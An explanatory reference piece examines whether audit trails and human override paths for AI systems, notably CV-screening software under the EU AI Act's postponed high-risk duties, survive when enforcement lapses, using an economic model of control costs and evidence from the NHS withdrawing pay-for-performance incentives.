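# Do audit trails and human overrides survive when enforcement lapses? Compliance-driven and engineering-driven controls in AI

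## Audit trails, override paths and the AI rules that were postponed

A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure, such as a second signature on a large payment or a relief valve on a boiler. Two controls recur in rules for artificial intelligence (AI). An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what a system and its operators did. An override path is everything a person needs to reject, reverse or stop a system's output. It has four parts, which do little good if any one is missing: a signal that something may be wrong, the judgement to tell whether it is, the authority to act against the system, and a mechanism that works when the person uses it.

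The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires audit trails and human overrides in the systems it classes as high-risk. For a large group of those systems, including recruitment software, the duties were to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the start to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, no authority can use those provisions to demand either control. Whether companies will build such controls anyway, or keep the ones they have, is an open question.

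Whether a control survives a lapse in enforcement depends largely on why it exists. A compliance-driven control exists because an outside party, such as a regulator or a large customer, requires proof of it. An engineering-driven control exists because the people who run the system need it to do their work. When the outside party goes away, a purely compliance-driven control loses its purpose, but engineers still need the controls they rely on. Most real controls are a mix of the two.

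### A CV-screening system

Suppose an employer buys a CV-screening system from a software vendor that scores 200 applications a day and logs each score. A recruiter can reverse any result, so an applicant with a low score may still get an interview. This arrangement would be ordinary. *AI In HR* (2026), by the law firm Kinstellar, describes AI as already part of day-to-day personnel work at most large employers, though it gives no figures.

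The vendor's engineers want the log for their own work, to find out why scores went wrong and to catch drift, the gradual departure of incoming data from the data on which they trained the model. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide matches routine practices such as drift detection and experiment tracking to individual clauses of the AI Act's article on logging. One log can therefore serve both the engineers and a regulator. But the engineers need only the inputs, the model version and the score, and they may be content to delete everything after a few weeks. A rejected applicant's lawyer would also want the name of the recruiter who reversed a score and protection against later editing, which are of little use to the engineers, and would want the log kept for longer.

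The same is largely true of overrides. A recruiter with a post to fill wants to be able to advance a good candidate whom the system has scored badly. Having to justify each reversal in writing mostly helps whoever checks her work later. So compliance-driven and engineering-driven controls differ in degree, and a single control often has elements of both.

Either kind of control can fail while it still exists on paper. In symbolic compliance, an organisation adopts the visible form of a control without changing what it does. For example, an employer installs a "reverse" button but gives recruiters no time to use it. In control decay, a control gradually loses its effect, as when a software update garbles the log format and nobody opens a log file for a year. Kinstellar, a law firm, makes a similar distinction when it advises employers to build "governance structures that actually work, not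 documentation that merely demonstrates compliance". The firm has an interest in selling help with either, but the distinction is still valid.

### What the AI Act requires of the system

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The system counts as high-risk because recruitment falls under employment in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Annex I lists product-safety laws, through which the Act also covers AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

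*Article 12*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires that a high-risk system be technically able to log events automatically over its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the article also sets minimum contents: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It sets no minimum contents for CV-screening systems. The appliedAI Institute observes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

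A log can therefore fall short of an audit trail. If the employer's log consisted of 200 lines a day, each with a time, an applicant number and a score, the vendor could plausibly argue that it met Article 12. Yet an outsider could not tell from those lines why a given applicant failed, or whether any recruiter looked at the case. The log would also need to include the CV as the system read it, the model version, the cut-off score in use that day, and a record of any reversal with the name of the person who made it. Article 12 also does not settle what should happen when the logging service breaks down. The system might continue scoring without records, or it might fail closed, which means that it stops operating when a control is unavailable.

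Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs, and *Article 26*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. For the CV-screening system, six months of logs would cover about 26,000 scores, counting only working days. Each duty covers only logs under that party's control. If the vendor hosts the software, the logs may be on the vendor's servers, and the employer then has whatever access its contract gives it.

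The override path comes mainly from *Article 14*, again in the Commission's edition. The provider must deliver the system in such a form that the people assigned to oversee it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
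- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

The list covers three of the four parts of an override path: the signal, the judgement and the mechanism. The fourth, authority, comes from Article 26, which requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The provider may build the oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, so part of the path can be a paragraph in a manual that the employer has to put into practice.

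These provisions require that people be able to override the system. Article 14 doesn't specify how many scores a recruiter must look at or how often she should disagree with them. It does require two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses, but a CV score needs no such confirmation. The article also doesn't require a proof test, which is a periodic trial that shows whether a rarely used safety function still works. An employer could satisfy much of the article by having a capable recruiter and a working override button, even if she has never pressed it.

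Article 26 also requires the employer to monitor the system, to tell applicants it is in use, and to suspend it and notify the vendor and the authorities if it may present a risk. Before the delay became law, *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that many deployers regard these duties as "the vendor's job". This is one adviser's experience with clients, not a survey, but it suggests that some of the controls did not exist even when the August 2026 deadline still stood.

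### The new timetable

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the delay. It is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. It sets new starting dates for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. Articles 12 and 14 are in Section 2 and Articles 19 and 26 are in Section 3, so the delay covers every duty described above. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates alongside those that did not change.

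| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems under Annex III (recruitment, education, credit, law enforcement) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I (AI in regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Prohibited practices and staff AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
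| Transparency towards users (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| New bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a general pause, and law firms have mostly told their clients to keep preparing. Today, the employer with the CV-screening system may not use emotion recognition on its staff except for medical or safety reasons, and it must take measures to support their AI literacy. It is also subject to data-protection law, which has its own provisions on automated decisions, and to national labour law, which in Austria can involve the works council, as Kinstellar notes. But no part of the AI Act that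 currently applies requires an event log or an override for such a system.

The amendment also decides what happens to systems already on sale, which may matter as much as the dates for whether controls survive. Under the revised Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system first marketed before the new starting date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Recital 39 extends this exemption from single units to whole models, so once a vendor has lawfully sold one copy, it may go on selling identical copies with no additional obligations. If the vendor brings the CV-screening system to market in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, neither the vendor nor the employer ever has to meet Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26. Systems intended for public authorities, by contrast, must comply by 2 August 2030. An exemption for older systems existed before the amendment, but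 its cut-off for Annex III systems was August 2026, so the delay exempts another sixteen months of products. The recital does not explain whether retraining a model on new CVs counts as a significant change of design, which would end the exemption.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

The legislators give the official reason for the postponement in recital 40. (Recitals are the part of an EU law in which legislators explain their reasons.) They say that standards, common specifications and alternative guidance arrived late, and that the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were also set up late. According to the recital, these delays threatened to raise the cost of compliance so far that the original date was no longer justified.

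The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards help providers show that they meet the law's requirements, because the law presumes that a system following the standard conforms. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee in 2021 to draft standards for AI. The work ran so late that in October 2025 they allowed some drafts to skip the final formal vote, a step they called exceptional and temporary (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

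The logging standard's delay supports the official reason, since companies still had no finished European standard for a compliant log in the summer of 2026. The draft was due to go out for enquiry, the stage at which national members comment on it, on 12 February 2025, but went out on 28 May 2026 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). A week later, neither this draft nor the related international standard on AI logging was final (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the companion standard on human oversight as still under development.

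A company could still have built a log without the standards. Their absence made it hard to prove conformity, which is what a compliance-driven control is for, but it did not prevent engineers from keeping a record they needed to run the system. The official reason therefore explains why the EU hesitated to enforce the duties better than it explains why any company had no log by August 2026.

The Commission first wanted to tie the new dates to the standards themselves, in a proposal it published on 19 November 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. In a set of answers compiled before the amendment passed, the Commission explained that the rules would begin after a transition period once it had confirmed that enough support was available, and in any case no more than sixteen months late for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I. Parliament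 and Council dropped the condition and turned the outer limits into fixed dates. This gave companies certainty, at least on paper. But the previous deadline was moved only six days before it fell due, so managers may reasonably wonder whether the next one will hold. Nothing in the new Article 113 delays the start if the standards are late again.

### Postponement, non-enforcement and repeal

An enforcement lapse is any loss of outside pressure. The term covers three situations, which give an organisation different reasons to keep or drop a control.

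When legislators postpone a duty, they delay its starting date before it has ever applied. Until the new date, a missing log or a useless override doesn't breach the duty, and the organisation may never have built either control. But it knows when it will have to comply.

Non-enforcement means that a law is in force but nobody acts on it. The AI Act's ban on certain practices and its literacy duty have applied since 2 February 2025, but the Commission's timeline puts the start of enforcement at 2 August 2026, eighteen months later. An employer that ran emotion recognition on its staff in 2025, with no medical or safety purpose, was breaking the law whether or not any authority could act. The duty still matters during such a gap because later enforcement can cover earlier infringements. For the systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, the amendment gives the office five years from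 an infringement to impose fines.

A repeal removes a duty and any reason to prepare for an inspection of it. The amendment contains some small repeals, deleting two items from the information that providers must register when they have concluded that a system in a listed area is not high-risk. It also weakens the AI literacy duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level.

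The high-risk duties have been postponed, but for a product that reaches the market before the new date and never changes much, the exemption in Article 111 makes the postponement work like a repeal. Most of the evidence from other fields concerns the withdrawal of pressure that had already applied. When a hospital loses a payment for keeping up a practice, or a regulator stops inspecting, the organisation has usually built the control, paid for it and trained people to use it. Such cases can show whether an established control outlives its enforcement. They are weaker evidence of whether a company will build one in the first place, and on that question they may make the European prospects look too good. However, a company under the AI Act has a date on which the pressure should arrive, while a hospital that has lost a payment may have no reason to expect it back. The comparison is closest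 for companies that had their logs and overrides ready for August 2026 and then learned that these would not be required until December 2027.

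## Why an organisation keeps or drops a control nobody enforces

Suppose two vendors sell the same kind of CV-screening software. One finished its event log in June 2026, while the other had only planned one when the EU postponed the deadline. The AI Act does not require either to log events before December 2027, and a log would be equally useful to both. But the first vendor may well keep its log while the second never builds one. The simplified model below shows why. It is this reference's own and combines two older ideas from economics, and its round figures do not describe any actual company.

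### Two thresholds

The model uses seven quantities:

- B, the control's yearly value to the operator, such as the hours that engineers save when they trace a fault;
- C, its yearly running cost, including storage, maintenance and staff time;
- p, the yearly chance of a sanction for not having the control;
- F, the size of that sanction, which may be a fine or the loss of a customer who insisted on the control;
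- K, the one-off cost of building the control;
- R, the one-off cost of removing it, for instance to rewrite other software that reads the log;
- r, the yearly interest rate.

A company with the control gets B every year and avoids an expected loss of p × F, or pF for short. In return it pays C every year. To build the control it must also spend K, and since that money could have earned interest elsewhere, the spending costs it rK a year. It therefore builds if

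B + pF ≥ C + rK.

Once the control exists, the company can't get K back, so K drops out of the choice. Removing the control would save C a year but cost R once, which is equivalent to rR a year. The company therefore keeps the control if

B + pF ≥ C − rR.

In thousands of euros, let C = 100, K = 400 and R = 50, with an interest rate of 10%. The threshold for building is then 100 + 40 = 140, and the threshold for keeping is 100 − 5 = 95. Let pF be 90 while authorities enforce the law, for example with a 3% yearly chance of a €3 million fine.

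If B = 100, the company builds, because 190 is well above 140. When enforcement lapses and pF falls to 0, it still has 100 against a threshold of 95, and the control survives. If B = 60, the company also builds, because 150 is above 140, but it drops the control after the lapse, because 60 is below 95. Now suppose that enforcement lapses before the company with B = 100 has started work. It compares 100 with 140 and never builds. The same comparison for every value of B gives four ranges:

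| Yearly value to the operator (B) | While authorities enforce the law | If enforcement lapses after building | If enforcement lapses before building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | Does not build | Has nothing to drop | Does not build |
| 50 to just under 95 | Builds | Drops it | Does not build |
| 95 to just under 140 | Builds | Keeps it | Does not build |
| 140 or more | Builds | Keeps it | Builds |

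Controls worth 50 to 95 are compliance-driven, since a company builds and keeps them only because of the sanction. Controls worth 140 or more are engineering-driven, and the company has them with or without a regulator. Between those ranges, whether the company keeps a control depends on whether it had already built it when enforcement stopped.

B includes only the value to the operator. A rejected applicant may gain a great deal from a log that shows who looked at her case, but B excludes that gain unless a court, a regulator or a customer makes it matter to the company. This exclusion matters more when a company can drop parts of a control separately. Suppose recording inputs, model versions and scores costs 60 a year and is worth 90 to the engineers, while recording recruiters' names and protecting the file against editing costs 40 and is worth 10. If the company has to keep or drop the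 log as a whole, it keeps it, because the log's total value of 100 equals its total cost. If it can drop the parts separately, it keeps the part the engineers use and drops the rest, even if removing the rest accounts for the full 50 of R, because 10 is below 40 − 5 = 35. The company then still has a log, but an outsider can no longer use it to reconstruct what happened.

### The expected sanction

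The term pF comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources elsewhere. He intended the analysis for all violations, including tax evasion and traffic offences, so it extends to a company that runs a system without a required log. If an offence brings in Y and the punishment is F, the offender's expected utility is pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U is the utility of a given income. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pF. The vendor with B = 60 would save 140 − 60 = 80 a year by doing without the log, which is less than the expected sanction of 90, so it builds the log.

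Punishment can be reduced to the single product pF only if the offender is indifferent to risk. A 3% chance of losing €3 million and a 0.3% chance of losing €30 million both give an expected loss of €90,000, but a cautious company would fear the second more. Becker showed that people who dislike risk are deterred more by a given percentage increase in the punishment than by the same percentage increase in its probability, and that the reverse holds for people who like risk. He noted that people with judicial experience generally believe probability matters more, which in his framework implies that offenders like risk, at least over the relevant range of punishments. We don't know whether the managers of software companies do too.

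When p is 0, however, neither the attitude to risk nor the size of the fine matters. A law that relies on heavy fines and few inspections is vulnerable to cuts in the inspectorate's budget, which can remove most of the pressure to comply while the fines on paper stay the same. Becker's account of public spending suggests that such laws will be common. Catching offenders takes police, judges and juries, so governments face steady political pressure to spend less on detection and compensate with severe punishment.

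Becker also included a person's willingness to break the law in a catch-all variable, which the model here omits. Some companies comply because they feel obliged to obey the law. That attitude would lead them to keep a control when a law goes unenforced, but not when the law is postponed, because a company without a log is then breaking no law.

### Why a finished control is easier to keep than to start

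The gap between the two thresholds comes from sunk costs, which a company cannot recover once it has paid them. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an effect outlasts its cause, as when a company keeps a log after the fine that prompted it is gone. In the model the gap is r(K + R), or 45 with the figures above. If building cost 800 instead of 400, the gap would be 85. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a theoretical economics paper, makes much more general assumptions about how a firm's circumstances change and also derives that the range in which a firm stays as it is tends to widen as sunk costs grow.

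Uncertainty about the future pushes the thresholds further apart than interest alone does. A company that has built the control will accept a yearly loss larger than rR, because if it dropped the control and conditions then changed, it would have to pay K again. A company that has not built it will want a yearly gain larger than rK, because waiting may save it from an irreversible mistake. Real companies are therefore probably slower both to adopt controls and to drop them than the figures above imply. A company that keeps a control for this reason is avoiding a second payment of K. This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy of continuing because of past spending, since the first payment has no bearing on the choice.

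Whether a company keeps a control also depends on how long it expects the change to last. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that well-entrenched firms become more likely to leave when shocks are more persistent. A repeal is about as persistent as a legal shock can be, while a postponement has an end date. When pF falls to 0, companies should therefore drop fewer existing controls under a postponement than under a repeal, as long as managers believe the postponement will end on that date.

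For the two vendors, progress by the summer of 2026 may decide whether each ends up with a log, even if both would value one at exactly 100 a year. A vendor that values the log at 120 would not start from nothing, because the threshold for that is 140, but it would finish a log that needed another 200 or less, because the threshold would then be at most 100 + 20 = 120. At B = 100, even a nearly complete log isn't worth finishing, because any remaining spending raises the threshold above 100.

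A postponement close to the deadline rewards the companies that doubted the deadline. The vendor that met the old timetable spent 400 on a log whose yearly value only just covers its running cost, while its slower competitor saved the money. Anyone who saw this has a reason to start late next time, and managers may assume a lower value of p for the next deadline.

### When the pressure has a return date

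Setting pF to 0 exaggerates what the EU did, because the duties have a new date. A credible date preserves some of pF, which tempers the gloomier cases above, but it preserves much more for a company that already has the control than for one that does not.

Take the vendor with B = 60 and a finished log, which the simple rule tells it to drop. Running the log until December 2027 costs 40 a year more than it is worth, or about 53 over sixteen months. Dropping it costs 50 now and another 400 later if the duties arrive and the vendor has to rebuild. Let q be the chance that they arrive on time, and suppose that otherwise they never do, in which case a vendor that kept the log pays 50 to remove it then. Ignoring interest over so short a period, keeping is cheaper if

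53 + 50(1 − q) ≤ 50 + 400q,

which holds when q is at least about 12%. A manager who thinks the new date will probably slip should still keep the log.

A vendor with the same B = 60 but no log has no reason to build early, since each year of delay saves it money. If the work takes nine months, it can wait until March 2027, when it must decide whether to commit 400 without knowing whether the date will hold. If the duties arrive, the log is worth 60 + 90 − 100 = 50 a year, or 500 in all at 10% interest. If they never arrive, the vendor pays 50 to get rid of it. Building makes sense only if 500q − 50(1 − q) is at least 400, so q has to be about 82% or more. When q is between 12% and 82%, a vendor that already has a log should keep it and a vendor without one should not build it, even if they have identical views about the EU's reliability and identical uses for a log.

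The exemption in Article 111 weakens the reply further, because q is effectively 0 for any product it covers, whatever the legislators do. The date matters for such a product only if the vendor may redesign it or sell it to public-sector customers. Data-protection and labour law still put some pressure on vendors, because a vendor that might have to explain a rejection in court has a pF above 0 even without the AI Act.

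### Controls that exist only on paper

Besides a working control or none, the company often has a third option, symbolic compliance, which is usually cheaper than a working control. Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic explanation of why organisations choose it in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt the offices, programmes and procedures that their society regards as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival, whether or not the procedures work. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and close checking would expose the misfit. Organisations therefore separate their formal structure from their daily activity, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They keep goals vague, leave the work to professionals, avoid collecting data on results, and turn inspection into a ceremony.

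The vendor's calculation would change considerably if it could keep a paper version of the log. Suppose this version costs 50 to set up and 20 a year to run, for a total yearly cost of 25, and is of no use to the engineers. If inspectors check only that a log exists, it fully protects the vendor against the expected sanction of 90, a net gain of 65 a year. The working log gains the vendor B + 90 − 140, which is 10 when B = 60 and 50 when B = 100, so both vendors prefer the paper version. The working log would be the better choice only if B were above 115. If inspectors detected half of the paper logs, the paper version would gain only 20. A vendor with B = 100 would then build the working log, but one with B = 60 still would not.

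Symbolic compliance therefore makes a control lose its effect faster than the two thresholds imply, and the control may have no effect even on the first day, while the law is fully in force. Its form may last longer than they imply, because customers, investors and insurers still expect a log and a "reverse" button after enforcement lapses, and satisfying them costs only 20 a year. Anyone who counts policies and buttons at that point will find that most have survived.

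How far this applies to AI is debatable. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their propositions, mainly with schools, hospitals and large firms, but did not test them against data in the essay. They also placed organisations on a continuum. At one end, customers can easily judge the output, so success depends on efficiency and a company has to organise around its technical problems. CV screening is probably some way from that end, because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Meyer and Rowan also thought that, under decoupling, committed staff often make things work informally, outside the official structure. A recruiter might well phone good candidates whom the system had rejected, without using the override button. The applicants would benefit, but the log would show no overrides.

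### When a penalty changes the motive

The model adds B and pF, which assumes that neither affects the other. The best-known evidence against this comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often collected their children late. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten private centres for twenty weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

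The six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups each per week before the fine, about 16 during the twelve weeks it was in force, and almost 19 in the four weeks after it ended. In the four comparison centres, the average fell from 10 in the opening weeks to about 8 in the closing weeks. So the fine made late pick-ups more common, and removing it did not reverse the increase.

The study is most often cited as a case of crowding out, in which people's own motive weakens once someone pays or watches them. On this reading, parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the wait into a service with a price. Hospital staff's hand-washing after monitoring ends may be another case. If enforcement has the same effect on engineers who used to keep careful records out of professional pride, then B itself falls during the years of enforcement. Even a small fall can matter, since a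 control whose value slips from 100 before the law to 94 no longer survives a lapse. Crowding out therefore makes decay faster than the model implies, and it could leave a company with a worse control than it would have had without the law.

Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation is different and involves no loss of motive. The parents' contract did not specify what would happen if they came late. They may have feared that coming late too often would lead to something serious, such as losing the place, until the fine showed them that a few shekels was the worst they could expect. Ending the fine gave them no reason to fear anything worse again. Applied to regulation, this would leave B unchanged and reduce the pF that companies perceive. A first round of trivial penalties could have that effect, as could postponing a deadline six days before it falls due. Decay is again faster than the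 model implies, because perceived pF may stay low even after enforcement formally returns.

Both effects may be smaller for AI controls than the Haifa figures suggest. The fine was under 1% of the monthly fee, and Gneezy and Rustichini conceded that a very large one might have stopped lateness altogether. Companies facing a regulator have much more at stake. Later evidence also suggests that the Haifa result is not a general rule. Respondents to an online survey about the day-care situation expected to be late less often under a fine, and they returned to their original answers once it ended. A French city that fined late parents did not get the Haifa result either, but its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort. Fines can leave people's motives worse than before, but that does not seem to be the normal case.

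### Drift without an accident

The rule for keeping a control assumes that a manager knows B and makes a single decision. Controls can also wear away through many small adjustments, none of which anyone would describe as dropping the control. The usual source for this idea is Rasmussen's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Rasmussen wanted safety researchers to study the constraints and pressures that shape people's behaviour instead of listing their errors. He described a system that runs from legislators through managers to machine operators, under strain from fast technological change, aggressive competition and changing regulatory practice. Psych Safety's summary of the paper, also titled *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, credits it with the model of "migration to the boundary", in which everyday work gradually moves towards the limit of what is safe. According to the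 summary, Rasmussen also held that people never follow rules to the letter, so a departure from the manual is not in itself a sign of trouble.

Suppose a recruiter reads the twenty lowest-scoring CVs each day in case the system has missed someone. In a busy month she reads ten. Nobody complains, so she stays at ten. The following spring her manager gives her a second vacancy to fill, and she reads three. The company can see the time each cut saves, but it can't see the loss of perhaps one good applicant in several months. R gives no protection here, because the review can shrink to almost nothing without anyone paying 50 to remove it.

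Rare accidents make B hard to estimate as well. Suppose a control is worth 100 a year, of which 70 comes from everyday use and 30 from a 1% yearly chance of preventing a €3 million disaster. Over ten years, about nine companies in ten would have had no disaster to prevent. Their managers could easily conclude that the control is worth only its everyday 70, below the 95 needed to keep it. But a decade without a disaster was likely even if the 1% was right, so it is weak evidence about whether that estimate was correct.

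Drift makes a control decay faster than the model implies. It can begin while the control is still enforced, if inspectors look at the procedure and not at how many CVs the recruiter reads. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a related systems-safety approach to AI and also treat gradual degradation as a way people can eventually lose control of a system. An accident can reverse the process for a while by reminding managers of the 30 they had stopped counting. By then, though, the recruiter who knew what a wrongly rejected CV looks like may have left, and the company has to pay much of K again to get back what it had.

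## What happened in healthcare when payment and monitoring stopped

The thresholds above imply that an organisation which loses outside pressure will drop the controls whose burden outweighs their benefit to it and keep the others. Checking this requires measurements from after the pressure ends, which are rare because whoever applied the pressure usually collected the data too. Healthcare has two exceptions. The British health service stopped paying family doctors for certain tasks but kept collecting data on those tasks. Some American hospitals stopped tracking whether individual staff washed their hands but left the counters on the soap dispensers running.

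### Paying doctors for what they record

The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) is a payment scheme that the National Health Service (NHS) introduced in April 2004 for general practices. General practices are mostly small, doctor-owned firms that treat patients under contract to the NHS. The scheme originally had more than 150 indicators and accounted for 20–25% of practices' income. A typical indicator is the percentage of patients with diabetes whose records show a foot examination in the past fifteen months. The NHS calculated these percentages from practices' electronic records and paid practices for reaching targets.

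The payments ended in stages. The NHS removed many indicators at the end of March 2014. Two years later, Scotland abolished the scheme to reduce paperwork and give doctors more time for patients, while England kept it.

Researchers use an interrupted time series to measure the effect of ending payment, because comparing the last paid year with the first unpaid one would mislead if an indicator was already rising or falling. They fit a line to the figures from before the change, extend it past that date, and treat the gap between the line and the actual figures as the effect. In Scotland, for example, 64.9% of patients with serious mental illness had a care plan on record in 2013–14, and the figure was falling by about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would have been about 62.9% in 2018–19. It was actually 24.3%, a shortfall of between 38 and 39 points.

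This method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else affected the figures at the same time. A comparison group that keeps the payment helps with the second assumption, because anything that affects both groups equally cancels out.

### How far the figures fell

The fullest collection of results comes from Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, a review of 30 studies, of which 11 had figures suitable for this method. For 31 indicators that lost their payment, the median change relative to trend was −10.7 points after one year and −12.8 after three. The middle half of the three-year changes ran from −21.0 to −4.4. The reviewers did not pool the results into one average effect, because they doubted that a single true value existed for tasks as different as a foot examination and a flu jab.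 The type of task did matter a great deal:

| Type of indicator | Example | Indicators that lost payment | Median change after one year (points) | Median change after three years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex processes | Foot screening in diabetes | 7 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Simple processes | Recording blood pressure | 7 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Intermediate outcomes | Blood pressure below a target | 11 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
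| Treatments | Flu immunisation | 6 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

Most of the fall came within a year, which looks more like a decision to stop than gradual drift. Under the model, this happened because R, the difficulty of removing a control, was close to zero. A practice can stop ticking a box without dismantling anything, and stopping saves staff time with every patient. An automatic event log, by contrast, keeps running until someone switches it off. The QOF figures are therefore a better guide to the parts of a control that take a person's effort each time, such as a recruiter's written reason for reversing a score. If those parts behave like the doctors' tick boxes, a sixteen-month postponement is long enough for most of the loss to happen.

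Practices may even have ended up worse than if the NHS had never paid them. Ho and colleagues had data on both the start and the end of payment for 14 groups of indicators. After three years, the median gain from introducing payment was 1.4 points and the median loss from withdrawing it was 3.9. The losses are well established, because the figures were mostly flat before the withdrawals. It is less certain that the losses exceeded the gains, which are harder to estimate. Before 2004 the figures were already climbing, helped by new clinical guidelines and other improvement work, so the estimated gain depends on how long that climb would have lasted. For some indicators, extending that trend gave values above 100%, and the reviewers left those indicators out of the three-year results.

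### England in 2014 and Scotland in 2016

Two studies, one with 12 indicators and one with 16, apparently supply 28 of the review's 31 indicators, so they do not independently confirm its findings. The earlier study, *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018), covered 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. It tracked 12 indicators whose payments ended in 2014 and six whose payments continued. All 12 fell in the first year, while the other six changed little. The largest fall, 62.3 points, was in records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure.

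The NHS tended to retire an indicator when performance was high and stable or when the task seemed less important than others, so those 12 were not a random selection. Doctors could reasonably have taken the end of payment as a sign that the work no longer mattered much, and cut back for that reason.

Scotland's abolition largely avoids this problem because it ended payment for every indicator at once. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 indicators in Scotland with the same 16 in England for three years before and after the abolition. After three years, ten of the 16 were significantly lower than the comparison with England predicted. The gap was 40.2 points for mental health care plans and 22.8 for diabetic foot screening. It ranged from 10.4 to 18.5 for blood pressure control, depending on the condition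 and the target, and from 2.1 to 5.0 for blood sugar control in diabetes. The five treatment indicators fell by 1.4 to 3.9 points, but none of those falls was clearly distinguishable from zero.

Within Scotland, where every indicator lost its payment on the same day, complex processes also fell most and treatments least. Differences between withdrawals therefore cannot fully explain the pattern in the table. They could have contributed to it, because the 16 Scottish indicators included five of the review's six treatments and no simple processes.

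Performance does not always fall when payment is withdrawn. Morales and colleagues list several studies that found no fall, and some of these results have an obvious explanation. One study covered eight earlier QOF indicators, seven of which were still linked to some payment. For example, the NHS no longer paid practices to measure blood pressure in heart disease, but it still paid them to control it, which they could not show without measuring it. In three other studies, payment was only one part of a wider improvement programme, and the rest of the programme may have sustained the work. Data-protection law and customers' contracts may sustain an AI vendor's log in the same indirect way.

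### Did the records decay, or the care?

All the QOF percentages come from patients' records, so a foot examination that a doctor doesn't record lowers the figure as much as one that never happened. A fall of 22.8 points in foot screening might therefore mean that thousands of patients went unexamined, or that doctors examined them but stopped recording it.

Indicators that appear to measure health are also ambiguous. Under the QOF rules, a patient with no recorded result counts as missing the target. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure and recent readings for 90 of them, of which 80 are below the target. It scores 80%. If it later records only 75 readings, with the same share below the target, it scores 67%, although nobody's blood pressure has changed. Scotland's actual figure for patients with high blood pressure fell from 79.0% in 2013–14 to 65.2% in 2018–19,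 a drop of about the same size.

Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so indicators based on them should have held steady if doctors had changed only their paperwork. But in the first year after payment ended in England, Minchin and colleagues found a fall of 12.1 points in thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid and of 10.7 points in cholesterol control for patients with heart disease. They concluded that the care itself had changed to some degree, although changes in documentation probably account for part of the overall decline.

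The difference of about 50 points between these falls of about 11 points and the 62.3-point fall for lifestyle advice would measure the effect of paperwork only if doctors had cut back equally on both tasks, and they may well have given up lifestyle advice more readily than blood tests. The declines in laboratory tests also varied. The Jersey Evening Post reported that, after three years, thyroid tests were down 9.2% and blood sugar tests for patients with serious mental illness were down 37.5% (both presumably in percentage points). Changes in note-taking can hardly explain the larger drop, because the laboratory reports blood sugar results automatically.

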